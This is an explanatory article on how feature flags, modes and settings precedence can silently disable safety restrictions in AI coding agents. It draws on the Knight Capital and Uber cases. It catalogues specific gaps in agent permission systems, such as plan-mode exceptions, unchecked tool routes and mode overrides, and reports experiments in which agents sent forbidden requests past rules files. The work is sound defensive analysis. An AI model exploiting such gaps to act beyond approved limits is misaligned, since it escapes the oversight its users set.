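# Feature flags, operating modes and the silent loss of safety restrictions in AI agents

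## What are feature flags and modes, and where do AI agents use them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and other software carries them out. Safety restrictions are rules, such as "change no files until a person has approved the plan", that vendors and users set to stop a whole class of harmful actions. Whether a restriction applies at a given moment usually depends on the program's settings, and a modern coding agent has many. Some are feature flags, which turn parts of the program on and off. Others select a mode, which changes what the program does with the same request. Engineers used both long before AI agents existed, and both have caused problems. The trading firm Knight Capital suffered heavy losses in 2012 because of a reused flag, and airline pilots have lost track of what their automated flight controls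 were doing.

### Feature flags

A feature flag (many programmers say "feature toggle") is a setting that a program reads to turn a piece of its behaviour on or off without anyone installing new code. In the source code it is an ordinary condition:

```
if (flagIsOn("risk-check")) {
  assessRisk(action);
}
```

If the flag is on, the program assesses the risk of an action before continuing. Otherwise, it skips the assessment on the middle line and continues without an error, because skipping that line is the correct behaviour for that setting.

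A flag's value can be stored in a file on the user's machine or on a company's server, and it can differ between users. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team that turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of users while the other 99% keep the old one. Two people with the same version of a program may therefore be running different code, so a test result from one machine may not hold on another.

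Hodgson sorts flags by how long they live and how often their value has to change, and arrives at four kinds:

| Kind of flag | Purpose | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Ship unfinished or untested code, switched off, until it is ready | A week or two, sometimes longer for business reasons |
| Experiment | Send groups of users down different paths and compare the results | Hours or weeks |
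| Operations | Let operators turn off or reduce a feature quickly | Mostly short; a few stay almost indefinitely |
| Permission | Give some users, such as paying customers, features that others lack | Several years |

The long-lived operations flags are kill switches that let operators turn something off quickly in an emergency. The lifetimes are a consultant's recommendations, and real flags often outlast them. Martin Fowler warns in *Feature Flag* (2010) that teams which never remove release flags end up with "a pile of toggles that nobody can remember how to use".

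Any of these flags could control a safety check. A team might ship a new check behind a release flag, then try it on half the users to count the complaints. Later it might keep a kill switch in case the check blocks too much, and exempt one large customer. Each step is reasonable but gives somebody a way to turn the check off.

### Modes

A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input does. With caps lock on, the A key types a capital. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control on which a viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. The phone rings, the viewer presses "mute", and nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The buttons look the same in every mode and the remote has no display, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

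Their second case happened to Degani. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot that the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over, and the car sped into an empty intersection.

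The design of the controls encouraged this confusion, so forgetting is only part of the explanation. Andre and Degani modelled the car's states and found that the switches are in the same position when the cruise control is merely on and when it holds a stored speed that the driver is overriding with the pedal. A driver who understood the system perfectly but didn't remember earlier button presses still couldn't predict what would happen on lifting their foot. Mode awareness is knowing the current mode and what the system will do next in it. Mode confusion is having a false belief about the mode.

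A flag is a named, stored value that someone can look up. A mode is a state of the running system, and several flags and other settings may together determine what it does. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a "plan" mode for working out changes before making them. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenCode's plan mode consists of permission rules that deny edits to everything except plan files, and a reminder text that the program adds to the model's input. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, and the user's own rules come after the built-in ones. A broad "allow edits" rule that a user wrote for other work could therefore override the denial while the mode was still called "plan".

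### Inside an agent

Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything around the model. In outline, each turn of the agent's loop begins when the harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to run a tool, such as one that edits a file or executes a command. The harness checks the request against the restrictions in force and then runs the tool, asks a person or refuses. It adds the result to the conversation, and the loop starts again. Because the model produces only text, no file changes unless the harness acts on that text.

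An enforcement point is the place in the code where the harness stops a forbidden action. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) includes enforcement in its definition of a harness, which must have a loop, tools, management of the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

An agent can have several enforcement points, which may not all cover the same actions. Guidance from the University of Vermont on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, says the agent can open a user's files with its built-in file tools or by starting a separate program from the command line. It can reach the same secrets either way, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

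Flags and modes affect nearly every step of the agent's loop. They can change the model, its instructions and the tools available to it. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has Plan and Default presets that set the model, its reasoning effort and the developer's instructions to it. In OpenCode, a rule that denies every use of a tool removes it from the list the model receives.

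The permission mode sets which actions an agent may take without asking a person. Google's Gemini CLI has four modes. PLAN allows only reading, DEFAULT requires the user's approval for each tool call, AUTO_EDIT requires it for shell commands but not for file edits, and YOLO requires no approval. Claude Code has six modes, which a later section examines.

A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it is running, and the operating system enforces those limits. On Linux, Codex's sandbox can make the file system read-only apart from chosen folders and block network access. Gemini CLI's sandbox policies set which folders a command may write to and which network addresses it may contact, and these policies differ by approval mode. Changing the mode can therefore change both the approval prompts and the sandbox limits.

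Some settings come from the vendor over the network. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code fetches feature flags from the company but skips the fetch if, for example, the user has turned off telemetry (the reporting of usage data). Turning off telemetry can therefore change the permission mode. On several subscription plans, sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Without the flags, they start in the more cautious Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as asking the user before most edits, commands and network access.

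Setting the DISABLE_TELEMETRY variable to any non-empty value turns telemetry off. This includes 0, so a user who writes DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0 to keep telemetry on turns it off instead.

### Enforced and instructed restrictions

A user can tell an agent "never push code to the main branch" in two ways, and may think of both as rules. One is a rule in the settings, which the harness checks at an enforcement point. The other is a sentence in a project instructions file, which the harness passes to the model as text.

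Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the project file as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks the options by strength: project-file instructions express only a preference, permission rules are a control, and a sandbox sets a boundary in the operating system.

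Dhuri (2026) compared a rules file with an enforcing gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Four coding agents worked through small programming tasks with their permission prompts switched off, some with a 278-word rules file and some without. Three of the agents also faced planted temptations, such as a route marked "do not use" next to an approved one that refused the request. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service, and it made its decisions without a model. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary 5 times, 3 times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests in those attempts.

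These numbers don't establish how much a rules file restrains an agent, because attempts were rare and all five came from one agent. At three of the four boundaries, an error in the run script also kept the gate in place for every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so Dhuri could not test the file alone there. A more informative result, which Dhuri had not planned, came from two instructions in the file that conflicted on these tasks. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add idempotency keys, which guard against processing the same request twice. Three agents followed the first, but Codex followed the second, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. All four agents had the same file, so an instruction's effect depends on how a particular model interprets it.

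Restrictions enforced in code can have gaps too. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" does not catch the same operation written as "git -C . push". But an engineer can find and test this kind of gap, while it is much harder to predict how a model will weigh an instruction against everything else in its input.

Many modes combine enforced and instructed restrictions. OpenCode's plan mode, for example, has permission rules, which are enforced, and a reminder, which instructs the agent. If the rules stopped applying, the reminder would still be there. The agent would probably go on planning without editing most of the time, so the mode would look intact from the outside.

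### Silent failure

A restriction fails silently when it stops applying with no error, no alarm and no change in what the user sees. Claude Code ignores a rule that tries to match shell commands in a form it does not support, but this failure is not silent because Claude Code prints a warning at startup. The user still lacks the protection, but has a chance to find out.

When a check starts but cannot finish, it either fails closed, refusing the action, or fails open, allowing it. Codex has a reviewer named Guardian, a separate model session that assesses commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Barbaste and colleagues report that Guardian fails closed, so a command does not go ahead if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed answer. Similarly, Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a shell command, instead of treating the command as harmless. Failing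 open lets work continue when the checker breaks down, but it also lets unchecked actions through.

Failing closed helps only if the check starts. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a Python rewrite of a Rust coding agent that puts its additions behind 30 feature flags. One flag, GUARDIAN, controls an automated risk assessment before each tool runs. It is on by default, and a user can turn it off with a command-line option, an environment variable or a configuration file. The documented way to make the rewrite behave exactly like the Rust original is to turn off all 30 flags, which also removes the risk assessment. Because the program then never runs the assessment, no timeout or malformed answer can cause it to fail closed.

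The agent's behaviour may not reveal the loss either. In part of Dhuri's experiment, there was no gate between the agents and the mock service. Agents given a neutral text instead of the rules file still sent the service a forbidden request in only 7 of 45 runs. Nobody could have told from the requests in the other 38 runs that the gate was missing.

A user who sees the name of a mode, an administrator who reads a settings file and an engineer who reads the code of a working check can all conclude that a restriction is in force. Under what conditions can it still be off?

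## What happened when Knight Capital reused an old flag?

Knight Capital was a US firm that traded shares for itself and its customers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, old code on one of its servers began trading and did not stop, and the trades cost Knight more than $460 million. A counter should have stopped the code, but Knight had accidentally disconnected the counter seven years earlier. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case, is the fullest official account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

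### How the counter stopped working

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each.

SMARS had a function called Power Peg that sent out child orders in this way. As the exchanges executed these orders, a counter added up the shares, and Power Peg stopped sending orders once the total reached the size of the parent order. The counter was a safety restriction that Power Peg depended on to stop.

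Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order carrying the right flag could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. According to the SEC, this inadvertently disabled the counter within Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward, though a test would probably have exposed the fault.

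Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a Retail Liquidity Program to offer small investors better prices. The schedule was tight, with SEC approval on 3 July 2012 and a start date of 1 August. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) cites an observer who said that exchanges normally try a new platform on a few test stocks, while this one opened all at once. Knight's rivals do not appear to have had similar trouble, though, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

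Knight wrote new SMARS code for the retail orders. It was meant to replace the Power Peg code, and it reused Power Peg's flag. An order with the flag set to "yes" would now go through the retail programme.

In a comment on Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a much-shared blog post about the failure, Martin Barry pointed out that each order carried this flag, whereas a program normally reads a feature flag from its settings. He argued that turning the flag off was probably not easy, because Knight would have had to change the orders its other systems were producing.

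From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now had two meanings, depending on which server received the order:

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary handling | Power Peg, with no working counter |
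| New | Ordinary handling | Retail programme |

None of the changes that led to the failure looked dangerous when Knight made them. The code left behind in 2003 still had its counter. The counter stopped working in 2005, but by then nobody was using Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe as long as Knight removed the old code, as it intended to. A server that misses an update often keeps working as it did before, so the eighth server, which missed this one, would have passed any test that used orders without the flag.

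### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of Knight staff in response to retail orders for pre-market trading. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The wording may also have made them easier to overlook, because Knight wanted Power Peg to be disabled.

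When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence without accounting for the shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes. They resulted in over 4 million executions (completed trades), roughly 19,000 for each customer order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, it made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over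 10%.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account, a holding account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

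Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades had taken place. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It produced no automatic alerts, could not stop orders, and in heavy trading fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The New York Stock Exchange phoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot quoted, but trading continued for roughly another 40 minutes.

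### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight's technology staff had to look for the fault while the market was open and SMARS was still trading. The new code was an obvious possible cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed it from the seven servers that had it, which returned those servers to the old version. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers started running Power Peg too.

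Programmers call this a rollback, and it is a standard response to a bad update. Allspaw (2013), in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, asks whether anyone should be surprised that engineers would try the last version known to work. SMARS's old version had worked for years only because no orders arrived with the Power Peg flag. The rollback restored the July code, but the August orders still carried that flag.

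Going back to an old version is safe only if the old version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it. Eric Minick, another commenter on *Knightmare*, noted that Knight had rolled back one subsystem and left the rest as it was. If Knight had also restored the programs that set the flag, the old SMARS code should have been harmless again. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped its orders before anyone had diagnosed the fault, but the SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

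### What the SEC found missing

The SEC brought the case under its Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders, which they might detect by price, size or signs of duplication. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule is still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

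The controls have to act before an order reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated trading "can rapidly compound". If any electronic system helps execute a trade, the checks must therefore also be automated.

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders examined parent orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, and the 212 parent orders were genuine. The fault arose later, inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges. As an example of such a check, the SEC describes comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it, which would have shown millions going out against 212 coming in.

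One existing control did extend to child orders and kept their limit prices within 9.5% of the best market price. It did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Knight also had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

The SEC also found that the SMARS group, unlike some other groups at Knight, had no written procedures for developing and installing code. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that Knight's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

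Knight paid a $12 million penalty, was censured and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, observed that some of the charges resembled a different regulation, which the SEC had only proposed then. These included the charges that Knight failed to retest old code and to have a second technician review the installation. The Market Access Rule mentions neither step, and the SEC based those charges on the rule's general requirement to manage risk.

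### What popular accounts add

Some details have changed as programmers have retold the story. The losses took Knight only to "the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), but *Knightmare* describes a company that "went bankrupt in 45-minutes", and *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), an academic study, also has Knight going bankrupt. *Knightmare* itself goes on to explain that investors rescued the firm with about $400 million. Knight merged with another trading company, Getco, in July 2013. By the SEC's dates, Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, not the eight given in both *Knightmare* and the academic study.

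Sources give two figures for the loss because Knight published an estimate the next day. Rexrode (2012), in *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch*, reported the estimate as roughly $440 million, and the SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. The SEC's announcement also refers to 4 million orders, but the settlement refers to 4 million executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

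It is unclear whether Knight had a kill switch. *Knightmare* says there was none. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that someone flipped the kill switch at 10:15. That account is undated, and its author describes it as second- or third-hand and partly from insiders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, which could be true whether or not there was a switch.

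The same insider account is one source for a popular explanation of the missed server. In that account, a convenience script was supposed to copy the code to every machine, but one machine was down for maintenance and refused the connection. The script continued and reported success. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) presents the script's silent failure as fact. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says both that the installation was manual and that the script failed silently.

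The SEC found only that a technician did not copy the code to one server. That doesn't rule out a script, but the insider account conflicts with the SEC on other points. It gives ten servers instead of eight and $7.65 billion in unwanted positions, while the SEC's two figures add up to $6.65 billion, so the script story is unconfirmed. Whether a script was involved affects the lessons to draw, because a second technician might catch a forgotten server but trust a script that reports success. According to the account, engineers also reused the flag because the message format had no room for a new one, which is plausible, but the SEC gives no reason for the reuse.

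The SEC's investigation found that the code involved was a discontinued function that Knight had once used for real trading. Soon after the event, the market-data firm Nanex had suggested that Knight accidentally released its own test software, the International Business Times reported.

### How much of the blame belongs to the flag?

Allspaw objects to asking, in accident investigations, what would have happened if one thing had been different, because this does not explain why people's actions made sense to them. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and its findings leave open what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, and whether the staff who received the 97 emails had seen similar ones before and learned to ignore them. Without those answers, it is hard to judge the individuals fairly. But working out which safeguards would have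 limited the damage does require imagining the morning with those safeguards in place.

If Knight had used a new flag, the missed server would not have started Power Peg. It might have rejected or mishandled some retail orders, which would have been a much smaller problem. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a dialogue about handling errors in programs, recommends that programmers leave the old flag alone and "add a new kind of message".

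*Knightmare* emphasizes installation and argues that an automated process would have prevented the disaster. Installing the code on all eight servers would have prevented the events of that morning. But if Knight had later rolled back the new code because of an unrelated bug, Power Peg would have started on all eight servers at once. Reusing the flag deserves more of the blame than the missed server because it made the previous version dangerous however carefully Knight installed the new one.

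The reused flag started the trading, but the loss grew so large because nothing stopped the trading automatically. A working counter would have stopped Power Peg once the 212 orders were filled. An automatic limit at the point where orders left Knight's systems would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Even a limit far above the $2 million set for the 33 Account would have cut the trading short, because Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.

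An earlier accident at Knight is another reason to blame the loss mostly on the missing limit. In October 2011, staff left test data in a different system after a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning the system used the data to quote prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added a checklist item, but it did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders that came from other systems or had other causes, and ten months later SMARS sent the erroneous orders.

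Allspaw would call some of this hindsight. He argues that terms like "reasonably designed" are so vague that regulators can decide what they mean after an accident, and that the same controls would have counted as adequate the day before. A commenter called JC replied that the SEC had asked for limits at the market gateway years in advance. JC is right about the exit limit. The rule left the amount to each firm's judgement, but its text calls for rejecting orders that exceed a pre-set limit, and Knight had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. Allspaw's objection is stronger for the emails and the second technician, which the rule does not mention.

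Knight had assessed its controls when the rule came into force in 2011 and concluded that they complied. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

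## How can a safety check exist and still not run?

The counter that Knight moved in 2005 still existed in 2012, but it no longer limited Power Peg. A check stops an action only if the action's code path includes the check and the current settings enable it. Either condition can fail in several ways, which an imaginary coding agent can illustrate. When a user puts this agent in plan mode, its status bar shows "plan mode: no writes". The agent can change files with a file tool, which writes directly to disk, or with a shell tool, which runs commands that may write files.

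### A route without the check

Suppose the developers put a check in the file tool and later add another tool that restores a file from a backup:

```
function writeFile(path, text) {
  if (mode == "plan") return refuse();
  disk.write(path, text);
}

function restoreBackup(path) {
  disk.write(path, backups.latest(path));
}
```

Restoring a backup overwrites the current file, so plan mode should block it, but the second function never checks the mode. Whoever wrote it may have thought of restoring as undoing a change rather than as writing to a file.

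The standard name for this fault is "missing authorization", which is entry *CWE-862* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. It is common in software of all kinds, and CIRCL's *Missing Authorization* lists 14,807 vulnerabilities of this type.

Claude Code had a similar gap. When a session enters auto mode, the program suspends any broad "allow" rule that would let arbitrary code run without the classifier's review. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.236 did not suspend such rules for Monitor, a tool that also runs shell commands. If a user had allowed the whole tool, the classifier did not review its commands, though it did review the same commands when they were sent through the ordinary shell tool.

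### Routes that test the mode differently

Now suppose that both of the agent's main tools have a check, but that different programmers wrote them:

```
// file tool
if (mode == "plan" && !bypass_available) return refuse();

// shell tool
if (mode == "plan" && new_checker && writesFiles(command)) return refuse();
```

The first flag, bypass_available, is true if the user started the session with the option to turn off permission prompts. The programmer may have assumed that such a user does not want to be blocked. The second, new_checker, is a release flag for a component that recognizes commands that write files. The vendor is turning this component on for a few users at a time. The status bar depends only on the mode.

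| bypass_available | new_checker | File tool | Shell tool | Status bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | Blocked | Blocked | plan mode: no writes |
| false | false | Blocked | Open | plan mode: no writes |
| true | true | Open | Blocked | plan mode: no writes |
| true | false | Open | Open | plan mode: no writes |

The behavior matches the status bar only in the first row. This is also the case a developer is likely to see, because developers tend to have the new component on and have no reason to start with the bypass option. They could test both tools, find both blocked, and correctly report that plan mode works on their machine.

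Claude Code has a documented exception much like the first flag. Anthropic explains that plan mode does not block edits in an interactive terminal session where the user could switch to bypassPermissions, the mode that skips permission prompts, even if the user hasn't switched to it. The model is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes ahead without a prompt. Plan mode still blocks edits in the VS Code chat panel and in non-interactive runs. Anthropic gives only one status-bar label for plan mode, "plan mode on". In October 2026, Anthropic added a one-time note to warn users when the exception applies.

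In the imaginary agent, one shared function removes the fault:

```
function allowed(mayWrite) {
  return !(mode == "plan" && mayWrite);
}

// file tool
if (!allowed(true)) return refuse();

// shell tool
if (!allowed(!isReadOnly(command))) return refuse();
```

Neither flag appears in the decision, so all four combinations of the flags block both routes. The vendor can still use new_checker to choose between two versions of isReadOnly, provided that both return false for any command they do not recognize. An outdated version would then block some harmless commands instead of allowing harmful ones. If the vendor decides to let users with the bypass option write in plan mode, a programmer changes the shared function and the change applies to both tools. The status bar can also call the function and show "no writes" only when the function would block a write.

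This is a small example of central enforcement, and it works only if every route calls the function. The backup tool would still need to call it.

### A flag that changes meaning

Like Knight, the agent's developers might reuse an old flag:

```
// March
if (new_checker && writesFiles(command)) return refuse();

// June
if (new_checker && writesFiles(command)) log(command);
```

Suppose an administrator sets new_checker to true in March. In June, the developers are trying out a stricter component and change the setting so that it only records what the component would have blocked. The line in the administrator's file is the same as before, so rereading the file would not reveal the change.

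Vendors also change what a setting covers. Claude Code's allowedMcpServers setting lists the outside servers from which the agent may take tools. On 20 October 2026 Anthropic stopped applying the list to some of the servers that administrators define in a separate file. A server that the list had blocked could then load after the upgrade, and Anthropic told administrators in the release note to put such servers on a deny list instead. An administrator who upgraded without reading the note would have had a weaker restriction even though the configuration had not changed.

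A program can also interpret a setting differently from what its author intended, right from the start. Claude Code lets users add their own checks, called hooks, some of which are plain-English text that a model applies. Until a fix on 8 October 2026, hooks written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", could allow the commands they were meant to block.

### A default for a flag that did not arrive

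Programs that fetch flags from a server need a value to use when the fetch fails:

```
new_checker = fetchFlag("new_checker") ?? false;
```

The ?? operator supplies the value on its right when the left side has no value. Here that value is false, which was a sensible default while the component was unfinished. If the vendor later turns the flag on for everyone but doesn't change this default, a user whose computer cannot reach the server loses the shell tool's block, even though the vendor's dashboard would show the flag as on for all users.

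A session may also fail to fetch flags because of a choice that seems unrelated to safety. Anthropic reports that since 26 October 2026, Claude Code's VS Code extension has turned off Claude Code's telemetry whenever the editor's own telemetry setting is off, and that those sessions fetch no flags. Losing the flags made the session in the earlier telemetry example more cautious, but it could make non-interactive runs less cautious. Before version 2.1.302, a non-interactive run with no chosen mode could start in auto mode if it did not fetch flags. Such runs now start in Manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the user has arranged for something to approve it.

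A system also needs a default for when a check breaks down. By default, Claude Code lets an action through if the user's hook cannot start, times out or exits with an unexpected code. In October 2026 Anthropic added an option, `onFailure: "block"`, that blocks the action instead. A user who wrote a hook as a safety restriction has to know about the option and turn it on.

### Settings that override one another

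Most agents combine several settings files, such as one for the user and one for the project:

```
settings = merge(userFile, projectFile);  // the project wins
mode = settings.startMode ?? "edit";
```

A user who has written "plan" in their own file can open a colleague's project, whose file contains "edit", and start in edit mode even though their own file is correct.

In Claude Code, a rejected project setting can still override the user's choice of starting mode. A project's choice outranks the user's, but as a precaution, Anthropic does not let a project file select auto mode. If a project file sets it anyway, Claude Code ignores the value but uses the built-in default instead of the user's choice. In recent versions, that default is normally auto mode for terminal sessions, so a user who has chosen Manual for every session can still start in auto mode. The status bar shows "auto mode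 on", so an attentive user can notice the change. If the project file instead sets bypassPermissions, which is more dangerous than auto mode, the session starts in Manual mode.

A check can also be skipped because an earlier step has already approved the request. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the order for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude Code, as hooks, deny rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally the developer's own approval function. If a developer allows only the Read tool but selects bypassPermissions, every tool runs, which the developer may not expect. This happens because the mode approves all remaining requests before the program reaches the allow rules. Similarly, the SDK generally doesn't call the developer's approval function for a tool that is already on the allow list. The SDK can warn about this, but Anthropic notes that the warning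 does not block any call.

An agent can also skip a whole settings file. The Agent SDK does not apply the rules in a project's settings file if the developer lists which sources to load and leaves out "project". Until April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), one unrecognized hook name in a settings file made Claude Code ignore the entire file, so a typo in the name of one safety hook could have disabled every deny rule in that file.

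### A helper agent without the mode

Many agents hand parts of a task to helpers, or subagents, which have their own instructions and conversation:

```
function startHelper(task) {
  return new Agent(task);  // mode defaults to "edit"
}
```

The main agent is in plan mode and asks a helper to investigate a failing test. The helper starts in edit mode and fixes the test. The status bar correctly shows the main agent's mode, but the shared function allows the write because it receives the helper's mode. The remedy is to pass the main agent's mode along with the task and stop helpers from choosing a looser one.

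In the Agent SDK, helpers inherit bypassPermissions, acceptEdits (which approves file edits) and auto mode from the main agent, and developers cannot override this for individual helpers. Anthropic's warning about these permissive modes does not mention plan mode, so a developer who relies on plan mode would have to test whether helpers follow it.

The model can also treat a session as being in a different mode from the one the program is applying. In Conductor, an app built around Claude, a fault caused Claude to treat a session as still in plan mode after the mode had ended. Conductor's *Improved Plan Mode* (2025) announced a fix. That fault is easy to notice because the agent refuses to do its work. The reverse, in which only the program has stopped applying plan mode, can go unnoticed, as in the earlier OpenCode example.

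### A mode change during an action

Time passes between a check and the action it approves:

```
if (mode == "plan") return refuse();
text = await tidy(text);  // takes three seconds
disk.write(path, text);
```

If the user switches to plan mode during those three seconds, the status bar changes at once, but the write still goes ahead. Checking the mode again just before the write would leave almost no time for this to happen.

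If the user switches modes while Claude Code's classifier is reviewing an action, the program discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested and normally asks the user instead. Until a fix in April 2026, a hook could approve a request while changing its input, and Claude Code did not check the changed input against the deny rules. Before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it for the rest of the session, even after an administrator turned auto mode off for the organization.

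### A control switched off because another is assumed to be on

Two controls can overlap, and developers often remove the one that annoys users:

```
if (sandbox_requested) ask_before_commands = false;
```

Relaxing permission prompts is reasonable if the sandbox is running, but the code tests only whether somebody requested the sandbox. Until October 2026, Claude Code's remote-control command accepted a --sandbox option that had no effect. A user who relied on that option and relaxed the prompts would have had neither protection. Anthropic removed the option, and the command now stops with an error if a user tries it.

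The same reasoning contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber told the investigators this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because nobody had designed the brake module to choose between two sources of commands.

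Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When its system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second before responding, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It did not alert the operator in the driver's seat when that second began. Afterward it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to take any further action.

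The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for one second. The operator had been looking down toward her phone, where she was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. In May, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the preliminary finding that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but the final report found that it did sound an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

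Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on. The systems avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British organization Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

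The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by turning off Volvo's systems without replacing everything they did. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, so both decisions made safety depend more on one person's attention. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so at least the radar conflict could be solved.

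Uber knew that Volvo's braking was off, so this was not a silent failure. Its mistake was to treat its own system and the operator as an adequate substitute. In software, the person who turns off one control may not know who maintains the other, and the team that does may not know that anyone depends on it.

### How likely is at least one gap?

Each place in a program that has to invoke a check is a call site, and each is a chance to forget. Suppose there are 30 call sites, with a 1% chance of omission at each, and that the omissions are independent. The chance that all 30 are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one gap is therefore

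1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

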